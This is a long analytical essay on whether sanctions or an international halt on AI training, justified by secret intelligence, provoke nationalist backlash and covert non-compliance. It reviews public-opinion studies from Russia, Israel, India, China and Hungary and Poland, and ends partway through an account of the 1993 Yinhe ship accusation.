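# Nationalist Backlash against Foreign Restrictions Imposed on Secret Evidence

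## What a nationalist backlash is and what secret evidence adds to it

Governments put pressure on one another through trade sanctions, export bans, demands for inspection and orders to shut a plant. The state or international body that imposes such a restriction is the sender, and the state it restricts is the target. Sometimes the sender justifies the restriction with undisclosed evidence, meaning intelligence wholly or partly withheld from the target. The target's government can then tell its public that the stated reason is a pretext for weakening the nation, a claim called the foreign-plot narrative.

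The development of artificial intelligence could produce a dispute of this kind. Suppose a government receives notice from abroad that a model its developers are training is too dangerous to continue, and that the proof is classified. A halt, meaning an international order or agreed rule that stops the training of AI models above some level of capability or computing power, exists so far only in draft agreements. No halt was publicly known to have been issued by early December 2026, so any forecast of how a target would respond is an inference from other disputes. The fear is that the government would call the order a plot, the public would agree, and the training would continue in secret.

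This fear depends on three claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true. The first is that undisclosed evidence causes more backlash than the same evidence would if the sender published it. The second is that backlash makes it harder for the target to comply. The third is that the resistance turns into covert continuation, where the government appears to comply but secretly continues the forbidden work.

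One step does not always lead to the next. A public may be furious over a charge even though it has seen the proof, in which case secrecy did not cause the anger. A government may face angry crowds and still give way, because the penalties are heavy or because it never much wanted the programme. The step from anger to concealment is the least obvious. A leader who has won applause for defiance has a reason to reject the restriction publicly and carry on (open refusal), since the public cannot applaud work it does not know about. States also cheat on agreements that never stirred any national feeling, so a target's cheating is poor evidence that backlash caused it.

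### How a rally effect is supposed to work

A rally effect occurs when outside pressure raises public support for the target's government or for the policy under attack. Backlash is broader and covers any hardening in the target against the sender or its demand, among the public or the elite, whether or not the government becomes more popular. Backlash can occur without a rally effect. Frye (2017), in *Do Economic Sanctions Cause a Rally around the Flag?*, found that reminding Russians of American sanctions did not measurably raise their support for the leadership but did lower their support for the United States. For a halt, backlash in this broader sense may matter more than a rally effect, because officials and engineers who have come to distrust the sender can obstruct its inspectors even if their president's approval rating does not change.

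*In defense of international sanctions* (Blauberger, Makaradze and Spilker) describes the usual case for sanctions, in which economic harm turns the public against the government whose conduct brought them on, rather than rallying people behind it, and the government must change its policy or risk losing office. The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung wrote the classic objection. In November 1965 the white-minority government of Ian Smith declared Rhodesia independent without Britain's consent, and Britain and many other states responded with economic sanctions. Galtung's *On the Effects of International Economic Sanctions* (1967) draws on personal observation and on informal interviews from January 1966, mostly with Rhodesian businessmen and with politicians from other African countries. He offered a general theory, using Rhodesia as a source of examples, and said that nobody yet knew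 how the dispute would end.

One article Galtung disputed, in the British weekly *Peace News*, gave six reasons why white supporters would desert Smith. They included an unmanageable economy, the governor's stand, unrest in the police and army, and the blank spaces that censors left in the newspapers. Galtung thought the list overestimated both the organisational power of the African population and the appeal of British symbols so far from Britain. He also doubted that many people worry about censorship of writers they dislike.

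Galtung instead saw solidarity under threat. Shops in Salisbury, the capital, put up posters of uniformed Rhodesians tightening their belts, as if called up for war. Newspapers printed a photograph of Smith on a bicycle. He noticed that the government could gain both from conspicuous sacrifice and from a show of normality, which leaves a sender few ways to weaken it. Decades later he reported something similar from Yugoslavia. In *Economic sanctions*, first written in 1993, Galtung (2006) held that the UN Security Council had unified the population where the Milošević regime might have failed. Even the democratic opposition, which was at odds with the regime over violence, thought the sanctions were unjust and based on the mistaken belief that Belgrade stood behind everything Serbs did. This evidence, too, comes from conversations in the region, not measurement. It does suggest a case in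 which proof could matter, because the opposition had no loyalty to the government but did not accept the sender's account of the facts.

A government under sanctions can also blame them for hardship, including hardship they did not cause. Blauberger and colleagues add that the rally can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because opposition politicians keep quiet for fear that the government will brand them traitors, and the public then hears only the government's version. Undisclosed evidence should deepen that silence, because a politician who might have risked defending a documented charge has no documents to cite.

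Control of the news has some of the same effect. Galtung argued that opponents of the Rhodesian regime could have been in the majority without knowing it, because they had no adequate way to express their views and so couldn't tell how many others shared them. A government that controls the press can also suppress published proof, though this has drawbacks and some of the proof leaks out, but it doesn't need to if the sender publishes none.

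Isolation also benefits some groups within the isolated country. Observers put the white opposition in Rhodesia at around 20,000 people, mainly in the press, banking, industry, law and teaching, though Galtung knew of no solid data for this figure. Under sanctions these people lost prestige to the farmers, who had to feed the population and whose inherited land tied them to the country for generations. Galtung expected legitimacy to pass to the sectors that favoured more apartheid. He also argued that sanctions can create new elites with an interest in prolonging the isolation.

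A nationalist backlash can occur without secret evidence. Smith's government had declared independence openly, and no one disputed what it had done. The charge doesn't have to be false either. Galtung remarked that his fellow Norwegians would be surprised and indignant if the Sami minority persuaded other nations to boycott Norway over discrimination, and he did not suggest that the complaint would be groundless. His theory gives reasons to expect backlash against outside pressure in general, and whether secrecy makes it worse is a separate question.

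Galtung's pessimism about sanctions has also held up only in part. In a 2026 review essay, Gerald Schneider, a political scientist at the University of Konstanz, compared the effectiveness of sanctions from 1949 to 2023 and concluded that their limited success during the Cold War may partly explain that pessimism. But he found support in recent research for Galtung's view that multilateral organisations coerce more effectively than single states. That finding concerns whether targets yield, not what their publics feel, but it suggests that a halt ordered by an international body is somewhat more likely to succeed than one ordered by a rival.

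### Why a sender keeps its proof to itself

*Secrets in Global Governance*, by the political scientists Carnegie and Carson, explains why a sender that wants to be believed often does not publish its evidence. A state that reveals intelligence about a violation can gain, since disclosure may lead to penalties for the violator. It may also lose, because others learn how it got the intelligence and change their behaviour. When both the gain and the loss are real, the state faces what Carnegie and Carson call a disclosure dilemma. During the wars in Yugoslavia, Germany released photographs taken by drones. This alerted Serbian leaders, who could then return to the mass graves and scatter the evidence. The American photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba were a diplomatic triumph in 1962, but by March 1963 the Director of Central Intelligence was circulating a damage assessment which concluded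 that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection.

The natural compromise is to publish the conclusion without the sources. Intelligence agencies call this scrubbing. In an earlier draft of their theory chapter, Carnegie and Carson give two reasons why it tends to fail. First, a scrubbed report lacks the detail an inspector or judge needs to check it, so it looks like an unsupported claim. Second, the sender nearly always has a stake in the outcome. They cite the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who argues that recipients who know nothing about the source may reasonably suspect manipulation.

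Showing the raw intelligence only to friendly governments does not solve the problem either, because they are seldom the ones who need persuading. Their example is the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia. An order to halt AI training would make this mismatch worse, because the government whose consent matters most would be the accused one, which is also best placed to close the leak, move the work or arrest the informant.

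One partial remedy is for an international organisation to receive the intelligence in confidence, vet it and announce only its conclusion. Carnegie and Carson estimate that almost half of international organisations have some procedure for confidential material, and they credit such a procedure at the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal with obtaining American intelligence that helped to indict Slobodan Milošević. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton 2014) similarly concludes that effective arms control verification depends on intelligence sharing, despite the risks to intelligence agencies and verification bodies. But states choose what to submit, so they can steer scrutiny towards some governments and away from others. A target that distrusts the sender can then say, often with some justification, that the organisation sees only what the sender wants it to see.

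Governments sometimes hide evidence of a violation to avoid encouraging imitation, as well as to protect sources. Carnegie and Carson show in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicity about one violation can prompt others, either because states learn that the rule is less widely respected than they had thought or because they feel threatened and want the same weapon. American officials hid what they knew about some nuclear programmes when they judged them irreversible and likely to provoke imitation. Something similar could apply to AI, though this is only reasoning by analogy. If a government published proof that a model had reached a dangerous capability, every competitor would learn that the capability was achievable, and detailed proof might help them achieve it.

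### What withholding costs in belief

A small calculation shows the price of silence. All the numbers in it are invented. An official in the target state starts out thinking it 50% likely that the charge is true. The official believes that the sender would make the charge 90% of the time if it were true. Because the sender has a motive to hobble a competitor, the official thinks it would also make the charge 60% of the time if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the official's belief after hearing the bare charge is

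(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60.

A very grave accusation has moved the official's estimate by ten percentage points. Suppose the sender instead publishes evidence that would appear 90% of the time if the charge were true and 10% if it were false. The same calculation then gives 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. The sender is equally honest in both cases, and the only difference is how hard it would be to produce the same signal if the charge were false.

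The official may also wonder why the proof is missing. Suppose a sender with a true charge withholds its evidence 70% of the time to protect its sources, while a sender with a false charge always sends no evidence because it has none. An unsupported charge then arrives 63% of the time if true and 60% of the time if false, and the official's belief ends at about 51%, almost where it began. If the official thinks an honest sender would withhold evidence only 30% of the time, belief drops to about 31%, so the official doubts the charge more after hearing it than before. The effect of an unsupported charge therefore depends heavily on whether an outsider finds the need for secrecy plausible. A sender loses less credibility if it can explain that need without revealing what it is protecting.

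On a rival view, a hostile government will reject any evidence, so secrecy changes little. This view can be represented with the same arithmetic. If the official thinks the sender could forge its proof, and so expects to see it 60% of the time even when the charge is false, publication leaves belief at 60%, the same as the charge alone. An official who starts at 5% instead of 50% reaches only 32% after seeing the good evidence. A government that is running a secret weapons programme already knows that the charge is true, so it learns nothing from proof and will deny the charge for as long as denial benefits it.

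Some evidence favours the rival view. Smith invoked "the Communists and the Afro-Asian bloc" in the speech that accompanied his declaration of independence, before the sanctions began. In Hungary and Poland, opinion divided along party lines even though the European Union made its accusations openly. Blauberger and colleagues found that 56% of government supporters there blamed the EU for sanctions, against 13% and 10% of opposition supporters. But the rival view is about committed opponents, and a target also contains opposition parties, scientists, civil servants and undecided voters. Disclosure could plausibly change how these people react. AI may widen this group, since a government knows whether it is building a bomb but may not be sure whether a half-trained model is dangerous.

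### What the cases can test

No recorded dispute allows a clean comparison between two similar targets that faced the same charge, one with the proof disclosed and one without. Each historical case tests part of the argument.

A false accusation is a charge that later proves untrue, whether or not the accuser made it in good faith. The clearest instance is the American accusation in 1993 that the Chinese ship *Yinhe* was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons. The case can show how such an error affects a sender's credibility, but it offers little evidence about covert continuation because there was no forbidden cargo and no programme to continue. North Korea in the 1990s can be used to study partial disclosure, since the United States showed satellite pictures to the IAEA's board. We cannot find out what ordinary North Koreans thought, so the case provides evidence about the state's conduct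 but hardly any about public backlash.

Iraq offers the fullest record of what a target hid, because inspectors and later an occupying army searched its files and sites. That makes it the best case for studying covert continuation, but it is hard to isolate the effect of secrecy there because bombing, invasion and a crushing embargo also affected Iraq over the same decades. In Iran, the dispute was about the evidence itself, intelligence documents that Tehran called forgeries and could inspect only in part. Iran is therefore a good test of the foreign-plot narrative, although many other things also fed that narrative, and it is hard to say how much of Iranian distrust the documents explain.

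The American measures against Chinese technology firms are closer to AI and involve consumers, companies and industrial policy. They can show whether security charges without published proof lead a target to build its own substitutes. But the target was free to build them, so a state that openly makes its own chips breaks no promise. The American order of June 2026 that cut foreigners off from two AI models is the closest in subject, but it is only months old. It also left foreigners free to train their own models, so it is better evidence about resentment at exclusion than about obedience to a ban.

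Survey experiments can separate the effect of a sanction from other influences because the experimenter decides at random what each respondent hears, which a historian cannot do. However, the experiments by Frye and by Blauberger and colleagues concerned sanctions whose grounds were public, and they recorded citizens' answers to survey questions, not what a government did afterwards.

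## What surveys in sanctioned countries have measured

Critics of sanctions often cite Russia as the prime example of a rally. President Vladimir Putin's approval ratings rose sharply in the spring of 2014, just as the United States began to impose sanctions, and stayed high for more than four years. Frye gives the dates in an essay for The Moscow Times, *Crimea, Economic Sanctions and Rallying Around the Flag in Russia* (2019). Pro-Russian gunmen seized key buildings in Crimea on 28 February, Washington announced sanctions on 6 March, and Russia formally annexed Crimea on 20 March. Comparing a poll from February with one from April therefore cannot show how much of the rise came from the taking of Crimea and how much from the sanctions, because both happened between the two polls.

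Frye avoided this problem by randomly varying what respondents heard. He ran two nationally representative surveys in Russia, one of 2,000 people in November 2016 and one of 1,600 in January 2017. Respondents rated their support for the Russian leadership from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The comparison group answered without an introduction, while other groups first heard a sentence about sanctions. Average support was as follows:

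| What respondents heard first | November 2016 | January 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.52 | 3.59 |
| The United States has imposed sanctions | 3.40 | 3.71 |
| The European Union has imposed sanctions | 3.46 | – |
| The United States imposed sanctions in response to the annexation of Crimea | – | 3.95 |

Support was slightly lower among respondents given the reminders in November, and slightly higher among those given the American reminder in January. Neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero, but this does not show that the reminders had no effect. Frye gives a p-value of 0.24 for the January difference of 0.12, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in four. Assuming an ordinary two-sided test, that p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.08 to +0.32. The January survey alone is therefore compatible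 with a moderate rally, but a large one looks unlikely because the November averages moved the other way.

Mentioning Crimea along with the sanctions clearly raised support for the government, by 0.36 of a point over the comparison group and by 0.24 over the group that heard only about sanctions. (Frye calls the larger figure 36 percentage points, but it is about a third of a point on a five-point scale.) Even respondents who were sceptical of Putin or had fallen on hard times rated the government more highly when Crimea was mentioned. Frye concludes that Russians were rallying around the annexation, not against the sanctions. This is the simplest reading, but he reports no group that heard about Crimea without the sanctions, so people may have been responding to being punished for something they were proud of.

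Reminding respondents of American sanctions lowered their support for the United States. In November, support averaged 1.92 among those reminded and 2.10 in the comparison group, and January gave a similar result. According to the Moscow Times essay, support fell among Putin's supporters but not among his sceptics. The sceptics, along with people who had suffered economically in the past year, instead lowered their rating of their own government when they heard about sanctions, so a flat average can hide groups whose views are diverging.

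Frye also told some respondents in January that many experts expected Donald Trump to weaken the sanctions. They rated the United States about 0.3 of a point higher than the comparison group did, and he infers that the damage to the sanctioning country's image does not last. But the prompt was about the prospect of relief, so the result does not show whether resentment fades while the sanctions stay in force.

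The Crimea result may be the most useful part of this work for a dispute over undisclosed evidence. The Russian government annexed the peninsula openly and was proud of it, whereas a secret programme gives the public nothing to applaud. A government accused of running such a programme can still try to win sympathy as the victim of a false charge, but the Russian surveys did not test whether this works.

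### Where opinion did harden

The main contrary evidence comes from Israel. In *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries*, Grossman, Manekin and Margalit (2018) found that the European Union's 2015 decision to label goods produced in the West Bank increased Israelis' support for hardline policies and their hostility towards Europe. The researchers then ran a survey experiment that varied the type of sanction and its sender. Respondents were likely to support concessions only if a sender they regarded as a key strategic ally imposed a comprehensive boycott, which the researchers call an extreme and unlikely circumstance.

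Part of the disagreement with Frye arises because Frye asked about support for leaders, while Grossman and colleagues asked about support for policies. An Israeli could reject Europe's demand more firmly after the labelling decision without thinking any better of the prime minister. Both studies also asked about attitudes to the sender, and Russians and Israelis both thought worse of whoever applied the pressure. A sender that wants a policy changed should probably give more weight to the Israeli result, since the sender can succeed without the target's leader becoming unpopular but needs the target to be somewhat willing to concede.

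The severity of sanctions does not fully explain the backlash either. Frye suggests that narrow sanctions on the firms and individuals behind the annexation gave the Kremlin little with which to mobilise ordinary Russians. Consistent with this, *Who rallies round the flag?* (2025) reports a milder rally in tweets by Iranian influencers under targeted American sanctions than under comprehensive ones. Yet Israelis hardened their positions in response to labels on olives and wine, a very light penalty. The labels carried a judgement about who owned the land, which may have offended people more than any loss of trade.

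Israelis have also become far more hostile to Europe since then. European Jewish Press, in *The EU is facing an unprecedented reputational collapse among the Israeli public*, reports a poll in which 67% of Israelis saw the EU more as an adversary and 14% as a friend. An analyst at the Mitvim Institute, which runs the poll, blamed European criticism and calls for punitive measures. The poll has no comparison group, and Israel was fighting a war in Gaza at the time, so the sanctions proposals are only one of several possible causes.

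Seitz and Zazzaro (2019), in *Sanctions and Public Opinion*, studied a real hardship that fell unevenly on Ukrainians. Russia cut gas exports to Ukraine during a trade dispute, and gas prices rose sharply. Using data on individuals' political and economic preferences from before and after the dispute, they compared people connected to a centralised gas or heating system, who felt the price rise directly, with people who were not. The connected group was significantly more likely to shift its preferences towards the Western-style political and economic systems that the Ukrainian government favoured. Seitz and Zazzaro interpret this as a rally, although it shows a shift towards the government's programme and doesn't directly measure the government's popularity.

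The study's comparison group makes it stronger than a simple before-and-after poll, but the group was not random. People on the gas network may have differed from others in ways that made them react differently to any quarrel with Moscow. If the result is right, it conflicts with the Russian finding that economically distressed people withdrew support from their government. The difference may lie in whom people blamed. Ukrainians could see that Russia had cut off their gas, whereas a Russian with a shrinking income in 2016 had several possible culprits. The Moscow Times essay adds that reminders of the economy's poor performance sharply reduced support for the Kremlin among both its supporters and its critics, although state media had worked hard to blame sanctions.

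### The stated reason and the accused government's rights

Those who impose sanctions choose how to explain them and what procedure to follow. Blauberger and colleagues tested how both choices affect support in an online survey in March 2023, with 2,000 respondents aged 18 to 64 in each of Hungary and Poland. Respondents saw five pairs of possible EU sanctions packages, chose one from each pair, and rated both on a seven-point scale from opposition to support. This was a conjoint experiment, meaning that the packages' features varied at random so that the researchers could estimate the influence of each feature separately. The exercise was hypothetical in Poland but partly real in Hungary, because EU governments had agreed three months earlier to freeze €6.3 billion of the country's funding.

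Outright rejection was not the typical response. The median rating was 4, the midpoint, and 43% of Poles and 46% of Hungarians gave ratings of 5 or more. Among people who supported neither the government nor the opposition, only 8% in Hungary and 11% in Poland blamed the EU alone for sanctions, while about half blamed their own government. Blauberger and colleagues acknowledge that such tolerance is more likely in EU member states than elsewhere. Citizens there hear other governments' views, and the accuser is an organisation their country chose to join.

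Respondents in both Hungary and Poland preferred sanctions for undermining judicial independence to sanctions for misusing EU money or discriminating against LGBTQI people. In Bulgaria, where the researchers ran the same experiment as a check, misuse of money was the most acceptable reason. They suspect that Hungarians and Poles had heard more debate about judges. If so, no single justification works everywhere, and people are less likely to accept sanctions based on a charge they have never heard discussed.

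Blauberger and colleagues also describe a 2021 study by Sejersen of American sanctions on Venezuela. Venezuelans were more likely to regard sanctions as legitimate, and less likely to rally, when the sender appealed to widely accepted norms such as human rights than when it called Venezuela a threat. Charges based on intelligence are usually that the target is a threat. A sender with secret evidence may therefore be at a double disadvantage, because it cannot show its proof and is making the kind of accusation that the public accepts less readily.

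Procedural fairness affected support less than the stated reason did. The experiment varied whether the accused government could justify itself before the decision, could appeal to the European Court of Justice afterwards, or merely had no vote. The right of appeal raised support in Poland, but procedure made little difference in Hungary or Bulgaria. Hungarians and Poles also did not care whether the accusation came from the European Commission's annual report on all members or from a special report on their own country. Blauberger and colleagues conclude that respondents significantly favour equal treatment and legal guarantees, but their results support this only for the right of appeal in Poland.

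The identity of the accuser mattered more consistently. Hungarians and Poles were more willing to accept sanctions that began with complaints from civil society groups in their own country than sanctions based on a Commission report. They also preferred sanctions backed by 20 of the EU's 27 governments to sanctions backed by 15, but liked those backed by 25 least. The researchers suggest that near-unanimity made people feel their country had been cornered. The first result suggests that when a sender cannot publish its evidence, a domestic source who confirms the charge could make up for some of what the sender leaves out. But a secret weapons or AI programme may have few such sources, and they would run serious risks by speaking.

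This experiment relates to secrecy only indirectly. A right to reply is of little use to a government that cannot see the evidence against it, and a court can judge an appeal properly only if it can examine that evidence. But respondents were not told whether the proof behind the EU's accusation had been published.

### When people hear both governments

Citizens of a sanctioned country usually hear the sender's justification together with their own government's reply. Liou (2024), in *Three Essays on the Initiation and Consequences of Economic Sanctions*, included both in an online experiment with 1,076 respondents in India, recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. All respondents read about the Citizenship Amendment Act of December 2019, which offered citizenship to irregular migrants from three neighbouring countries but excluded Muslims. They also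 read that opponents and supporters of the law were planning rival demonstrations.

The treatment group also read about an invented EU threat to cut off aid and restrict Indian exports unless India reversed the law. In the text, the EU said the law violated migrants' human rights, and the Indian government replied that Europe was meddling in domestic affairs and that India would defend its sovereignty. The comparison group read nothing about sanctions.

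On scales from 0 to 10, the treatment lowered agreement that everyone is equal before the law by 0.36 points, support for admitting immigrants by 0.40, and sympathy for the anti-government protesters by 0.32. It did not significantly change support for the protesters' demands or sympathy for the pro-government demonstration. The estimate for sympathy with the pro-government demonstration was −0.09 (standard error 0.14), and its confidence interval reaches only to about +0.19, less than 2% of the scale. This is better evidence against a rally effect than Frye's January survey provides, because the interval in that survey extends to 8% of the scale.

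So the Indian experiment produced backlash without a rally. Liou had predicted the strongest backlash among government supporters and moderates, but it appeared among moderates and sceptics of the government, while supporters hardly changed. In Russia, by contrast, sceptics who heard about sanctions had turned against their own leaders. The studies differ in too many ways for a firm explanation, but the Indian result suggests that a sender can't safely count on the domestic opposition. People who don't support their government may still resent a foreign threat to their country's trade. Liou found that the treatment made respondents see the EU as an economic threat, and that this perception accounted for part of the effect.

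Liou's experiment does not quite establish his conclusion that the target government's message prevailed over the sender's, because everyone in the treatment group received the threat, the EU's justification and India's reply together. Any of the three could have caused the shift, and the threat might have annoyed people even if their government had kept silent. Liou does cite two earlier studies, by Bracic and Murdie and by Greenhill and Reiter, which found that a government's counter-narrative can blunt foreign criticism of its human rights record. Measuring the effect of a foreign-plot narrative would require a group that hears about the sanctions and the sender's case but not the target government's reply.

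### Foreign pressure and official rhetoric in China

Experiments in China measure the opinions of a public whose government controls most of what it reads. In *The Impact of Economic Coercion on Public Opinion*, Gueorguiev, McDowell and Steinberg (2020) studied American threats over China's currency policy and found that coercion can reduce support for the change the sender wants. They also considered whether such threats work through people's material interests and through their national identity. The distinction matters in practice because a sender can compensate people for a material loss but has much less to offer someone whose pride it has hurt.

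Steinberg and Tan (2022), in *Public Responses To Foreign Protectionism*, ran three experiments in China and found that information about American protectionism lowered support for trade. Parallel experiments on technology cooperation gave the same result, as did a survey in Argentina. Some of the reaction was aimed at the United States, but they also found what they call generalised reciprocity, where people who learn that one country has closed its market become less keen on open trade with any country. By analogy, one government's restriction could weaken support for cooperation with other governments or international bodies that took no part in it.

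The source of the pressure also matters. Liou describes research in which human rights criticism from a geopolitical rival made Chinese citizens less aggrieved about conditions in their own country. The Israeli experiment is consistent with this, since only a key ally's boycott made people more open to concessions.

Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, found that an authoritarian government whose public is angry still has some ways to retreat. They ran two experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes, one with a hypothetical scenario and one that reminded respondents of recent events. Citizens disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened to use force. They approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government did not carry out. Official messages that linked present restraint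 to future success raised approval, as did reminders of past injustice at foreign hands.

In Weiss and Dafoe's experiments, memories of humiliation increased approval of a diplomatic approach, which is surprising because one would expect them to make compromise harder. A foreign-plot narrative may therefore help a government give way, because the government can denounce the sender, present compliance as patience and lose little support at home. A precise public commitment limits its room to do so. In experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, Li and Chen (2018) found that empty threats and commitments brought the government substantial disapproval, because people worried about China's international reputation. A leader who has called an accusation a lie still has several ways to back down, but would have far fewer after swearing never to admit an inspector.

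### Russia since the invasion of 2022

The full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised the same problem as in 2014, on a larger scale. Severe sanctions followed within days, so even careful timing cannot separate a reaction to the war from a reaction to the sanctions. Hammar's *The Invasion of Ukraine Increased Public Support for Putin* summarises a 2026 study that compared survey answers from before and after 24 February 2022, using data from Gallup and the Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation. Support for Putin rose by 13 percentage points. The paper, *The Effects of the Invasion of Ukraine on Russian Sentiments*, reports that anti-Western attitudes also grew stronger among most groups, but not among residents of Moscow.

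Russians do not seem to have rallied after every later shock. CSIS's *Russian Attitudes Are Shifting as the War's Effects Come Home* (2026) describes falling approval of Putin and growing support for negotiations after the partial mobilisation of September 2022, the mutiny led by the mercenary commander Yevgeny Prigozhin in June 2023, and Ukraine's incursion into the Kursk region in 2024. When Ukraine stepped up its drone strikes in April and May 2026, support for the war appears to have risen at first while Putin's ratings did not. Sullivan, Smeltz and colleagues found in *Few Russians Are Anxious about Western Sanctions* that people who reported economic hardship were more likely to favour talks. This is only a correlation, as people who already disliked the war may be readier to report hardship.

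The most direct measure of a foreign-plot narrative comes from a January 2025 survey of 1,615 Russians, whom Levada interviewed in their homes. *Russians Rather Endure Sanctions than Concede Ukraine War* (Smeltz, El Baz and Volkov, 2025) reports what respondents thought best explained the West's reaction to the conflict. Half chose hostility towards Russia, 30% a misunderstanding of the real situation, and 5% Russia's violation of international law. In the same survey, 77% thought Russia should continue its policies rather than make concessions to have sanctions lifted.

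This result favours the view that disclosure would change little. Russia's invasion was one of the most thoroughly documented events of its time, yet hardly any respondents accepted the sender's explanation. Russian censorship may partly explain this. The 30% who chose misunderstanding thought the West had the facts wrong, but did not accuse it of bad faith. Better evidence could in principle change their minds, or lead them to think that the sender should change its position.

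### How far the answers can be trusted

People in an authoritarian state may tell an interviewer what they think the government wants to hear. In *Polls Say Russians Support Putin's War*, Chapkovski describes a list experiment that he and Max Schaub ran to reduce this problem. Respondents see several statements and report only how many they agree with. A random half see one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share of people who agree with it, without revealing who they are. Chapkovski and Schaub concluded that a significant percentage of Russians were hiding their true views on the war.

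Fear distorts an ordinary poll more than it distorts an experiment. If caution leads everyone to rate the leadership half a point higher, the difference between the group reminded of foreign sanctions and the comparison group does not change. But the reminder may itself make people more cautious, in which case feigned support would look like a real increase in support. Frye judged that Russians in 2016 were willing to answer sensitive questions, but that judgement is harder to extend to the years after 2022.

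By November 2016, Russians had lived under sanctions for more than two years, so even the comparison group in Frye's experiment already knew about them. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a reminder, which could be much smaller than the effect of first hearing about sanctions. Liou's invented threat was new to everyone who read it, but respondents knew that nobody was about to cut off India's aid. The Ukrainian gas study avoids both problems because the price rise was real and people felt it at home, but it lacks random assignment.

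The experiments also measure answers given shortly after a prompt, and such reactions may fade within a week. Evidence from real events is mixed. Putin's ratings stayed high for years after Russia annexed Crimea, but *The Effects of the Invasion of Ukraine on Russian Sentiments* describes the damage from the mobilisation as temporary.

The widest gap is between attitudes and compliance, because these surveys seldom include the officials who decide whether to comply. Liou mentions one partial exception, a 2019 study by Terechshenko and colleagues of bureaucrats at foreign missions. Promoting human rights norms made these officials more favourable to human rights protection, but the effect disappeared when they knew that their country might be shamed. If officials who handle technical agreements react in the same way, a public accusation could reduce goodwill towards the sender among the people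 it most needs, regardless of the proof.

Kazakhstan, a third country rather than the target of the sanctions on Russia, offers rare evidence linking opinion to conduct. *Language and Political Attitudes in the Russian World* reports that people there who consumed Russian propaganda were more likely to justify evading the sanctions. In trade data, re-exports of sanctioned goods to Russia grew disproportionately after February 2022 from regions where people were more likely to encounter that propaganda. Those regions may also have had more Russian business contacts, and profit alone can motivate smuggling. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if hostile opinion makes it easier to find people willing to help with evasion.

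Larger reviews do not fill this gap. *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions* (Demena and van Bergeijk, 2025) pooled 37 studies of whether sanctions achieve their aims. Almost four decades of research had not produced agreement on the direction or size of the main influences. The meta-analysis did not pool studies of public opinion in the target countries, so it cannot corroborate the surveys above.

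### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varied whether the sender disclosed its evidence, so they did not test whether secrecy makes backlash worse. Frye's respondents knew about Crimea, the Israelis knew about the settlements, and Liou's Indian respondents read a summary of the law. Outside the sanctions literature, the closest study is *Do international rankings affect public opinion?* (Cavari, Efrat and Yair, 2024), which showed Israelis their country's place in published international rankings on human rights and the environment. Respondents reacted selectively, so publishing a judgement does not guarantee that people will consider it fairly, but the experiment had no secret ranking for comparison.

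The missing test would be fairly simple to run. Respondents in a possible target country would all read the same charge against their government and the same proposed restriction. One group would learn that the sender had published its evidence, and would read a summary. Another would learn that the evidence was classified. A third group could learn that an international body had examined the classified file and confirmed the charge. Half of each group would also read their government's claim that the charge was a pretext. If secrecy strengthens the foreign-plot narrative, that claim should persuade more people when the evidence is classified than when it is public.

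The researchers would need to ask whether respondents believe the charge, whether they want their government to comply, and whether they would approve if it continued in secret. Frye and Liou asked none of these questions. The researchers would also need a larger sample, because the difference between secret and open evidence is likely to be smaller than the difference between sanctions and no sanctions. If it were half the size of Liou's main effect, or 0.18 of a point on his scale, and answers varied as much as in his survey, they would need about 3,700 people in the two groups together to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Li and Chen's Chinese experiments had more respondents.

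## The search of the Chinese ship Yinhe, 1993

In 1993 American officials, relying on evidence they did not disclose, accused China of sending Iran two chemicals for use in poison gas aboard a container ship, the *Yinhe*. The chemicals were thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, and thionyl chloride, which can be used to make both mustard gas and nerve gas. Inspectors began opening the ship's containers about six weeks after it left China, and they found neither chemical.

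### Why American officials were so sure

The *Yinhe* left Dalian, in north-eastern China, on 15 July 1993 with a crew of 28, and the United States tracked and photographed it from the start. Earlier that summer, American intelligence had learned that Iran had ordered a large quantity of chemical weapons ingredients from China. In the Los Angeles Times' *Chemicals on Chinese Ship Usable for Arms, U.S. Says* (1993), an unnamed intelligence official put the cargo at "tens of tons" and said he knew it was going to Iran's chemical weapons plants. Secretary of State Warren Christopher claimed to have "reliable information" that chemical weapons were on board, according to The Independent's *US cargo threat*. That overstated even the American case, which concerned ingredients that also have civilian uses.

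John Tkacik, then chief China analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau, said in a 2001 interview that van Heijst excerpted that he and his colleagues thought the information was "solid gold". It went to the White House in the president's daily intelligence briefing, he said, and Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, had lost patience with China and insisted on stopping this shipment. Tkacik was speaking from memory, and some of his dates conflict with reports from the time. He puts the ship in Jakarta in late August, but newspapers had by then been reporting it near the Persian Gulf for weeks.

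His account suggests that officials treated confirmation of one detail as confirmation of the charge. The intelligence pointed to a particular container. When the ship called at Singapore, customs officers found that container listed on its manifest, bound for the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas. They could not look inside because the containers stood too close together for the doors to open. The manifest showed that the informant knew something real about the ship, but nobody had seen the chemicals.

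Some officials had private doubts. One asked whether China was setting the United States up. The analysts who compared the reports judged them fairly good by their own standards but did not rule out deception. Christopher and others expressed none of these doubts publicly. A government that withholds its sources can easily withhold its doubts too, so outsiders cannot tell whether a charge is probable or certain.

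### What Washington told Beijing

American officials wanted China to act but feared that a warning would give someone time to dispose of the evidence. According to Tkacik, they first asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry in general terms whether Chinese law allowed the sale of such a chemical abroad. The ministry answered the next day that a sale to Iran would be illegal. The Americans waited until the *Yinhe* had left Chinese ports, and then the ambassador, Stapleton Roy, told the ministry that they had intelligence about the ship.

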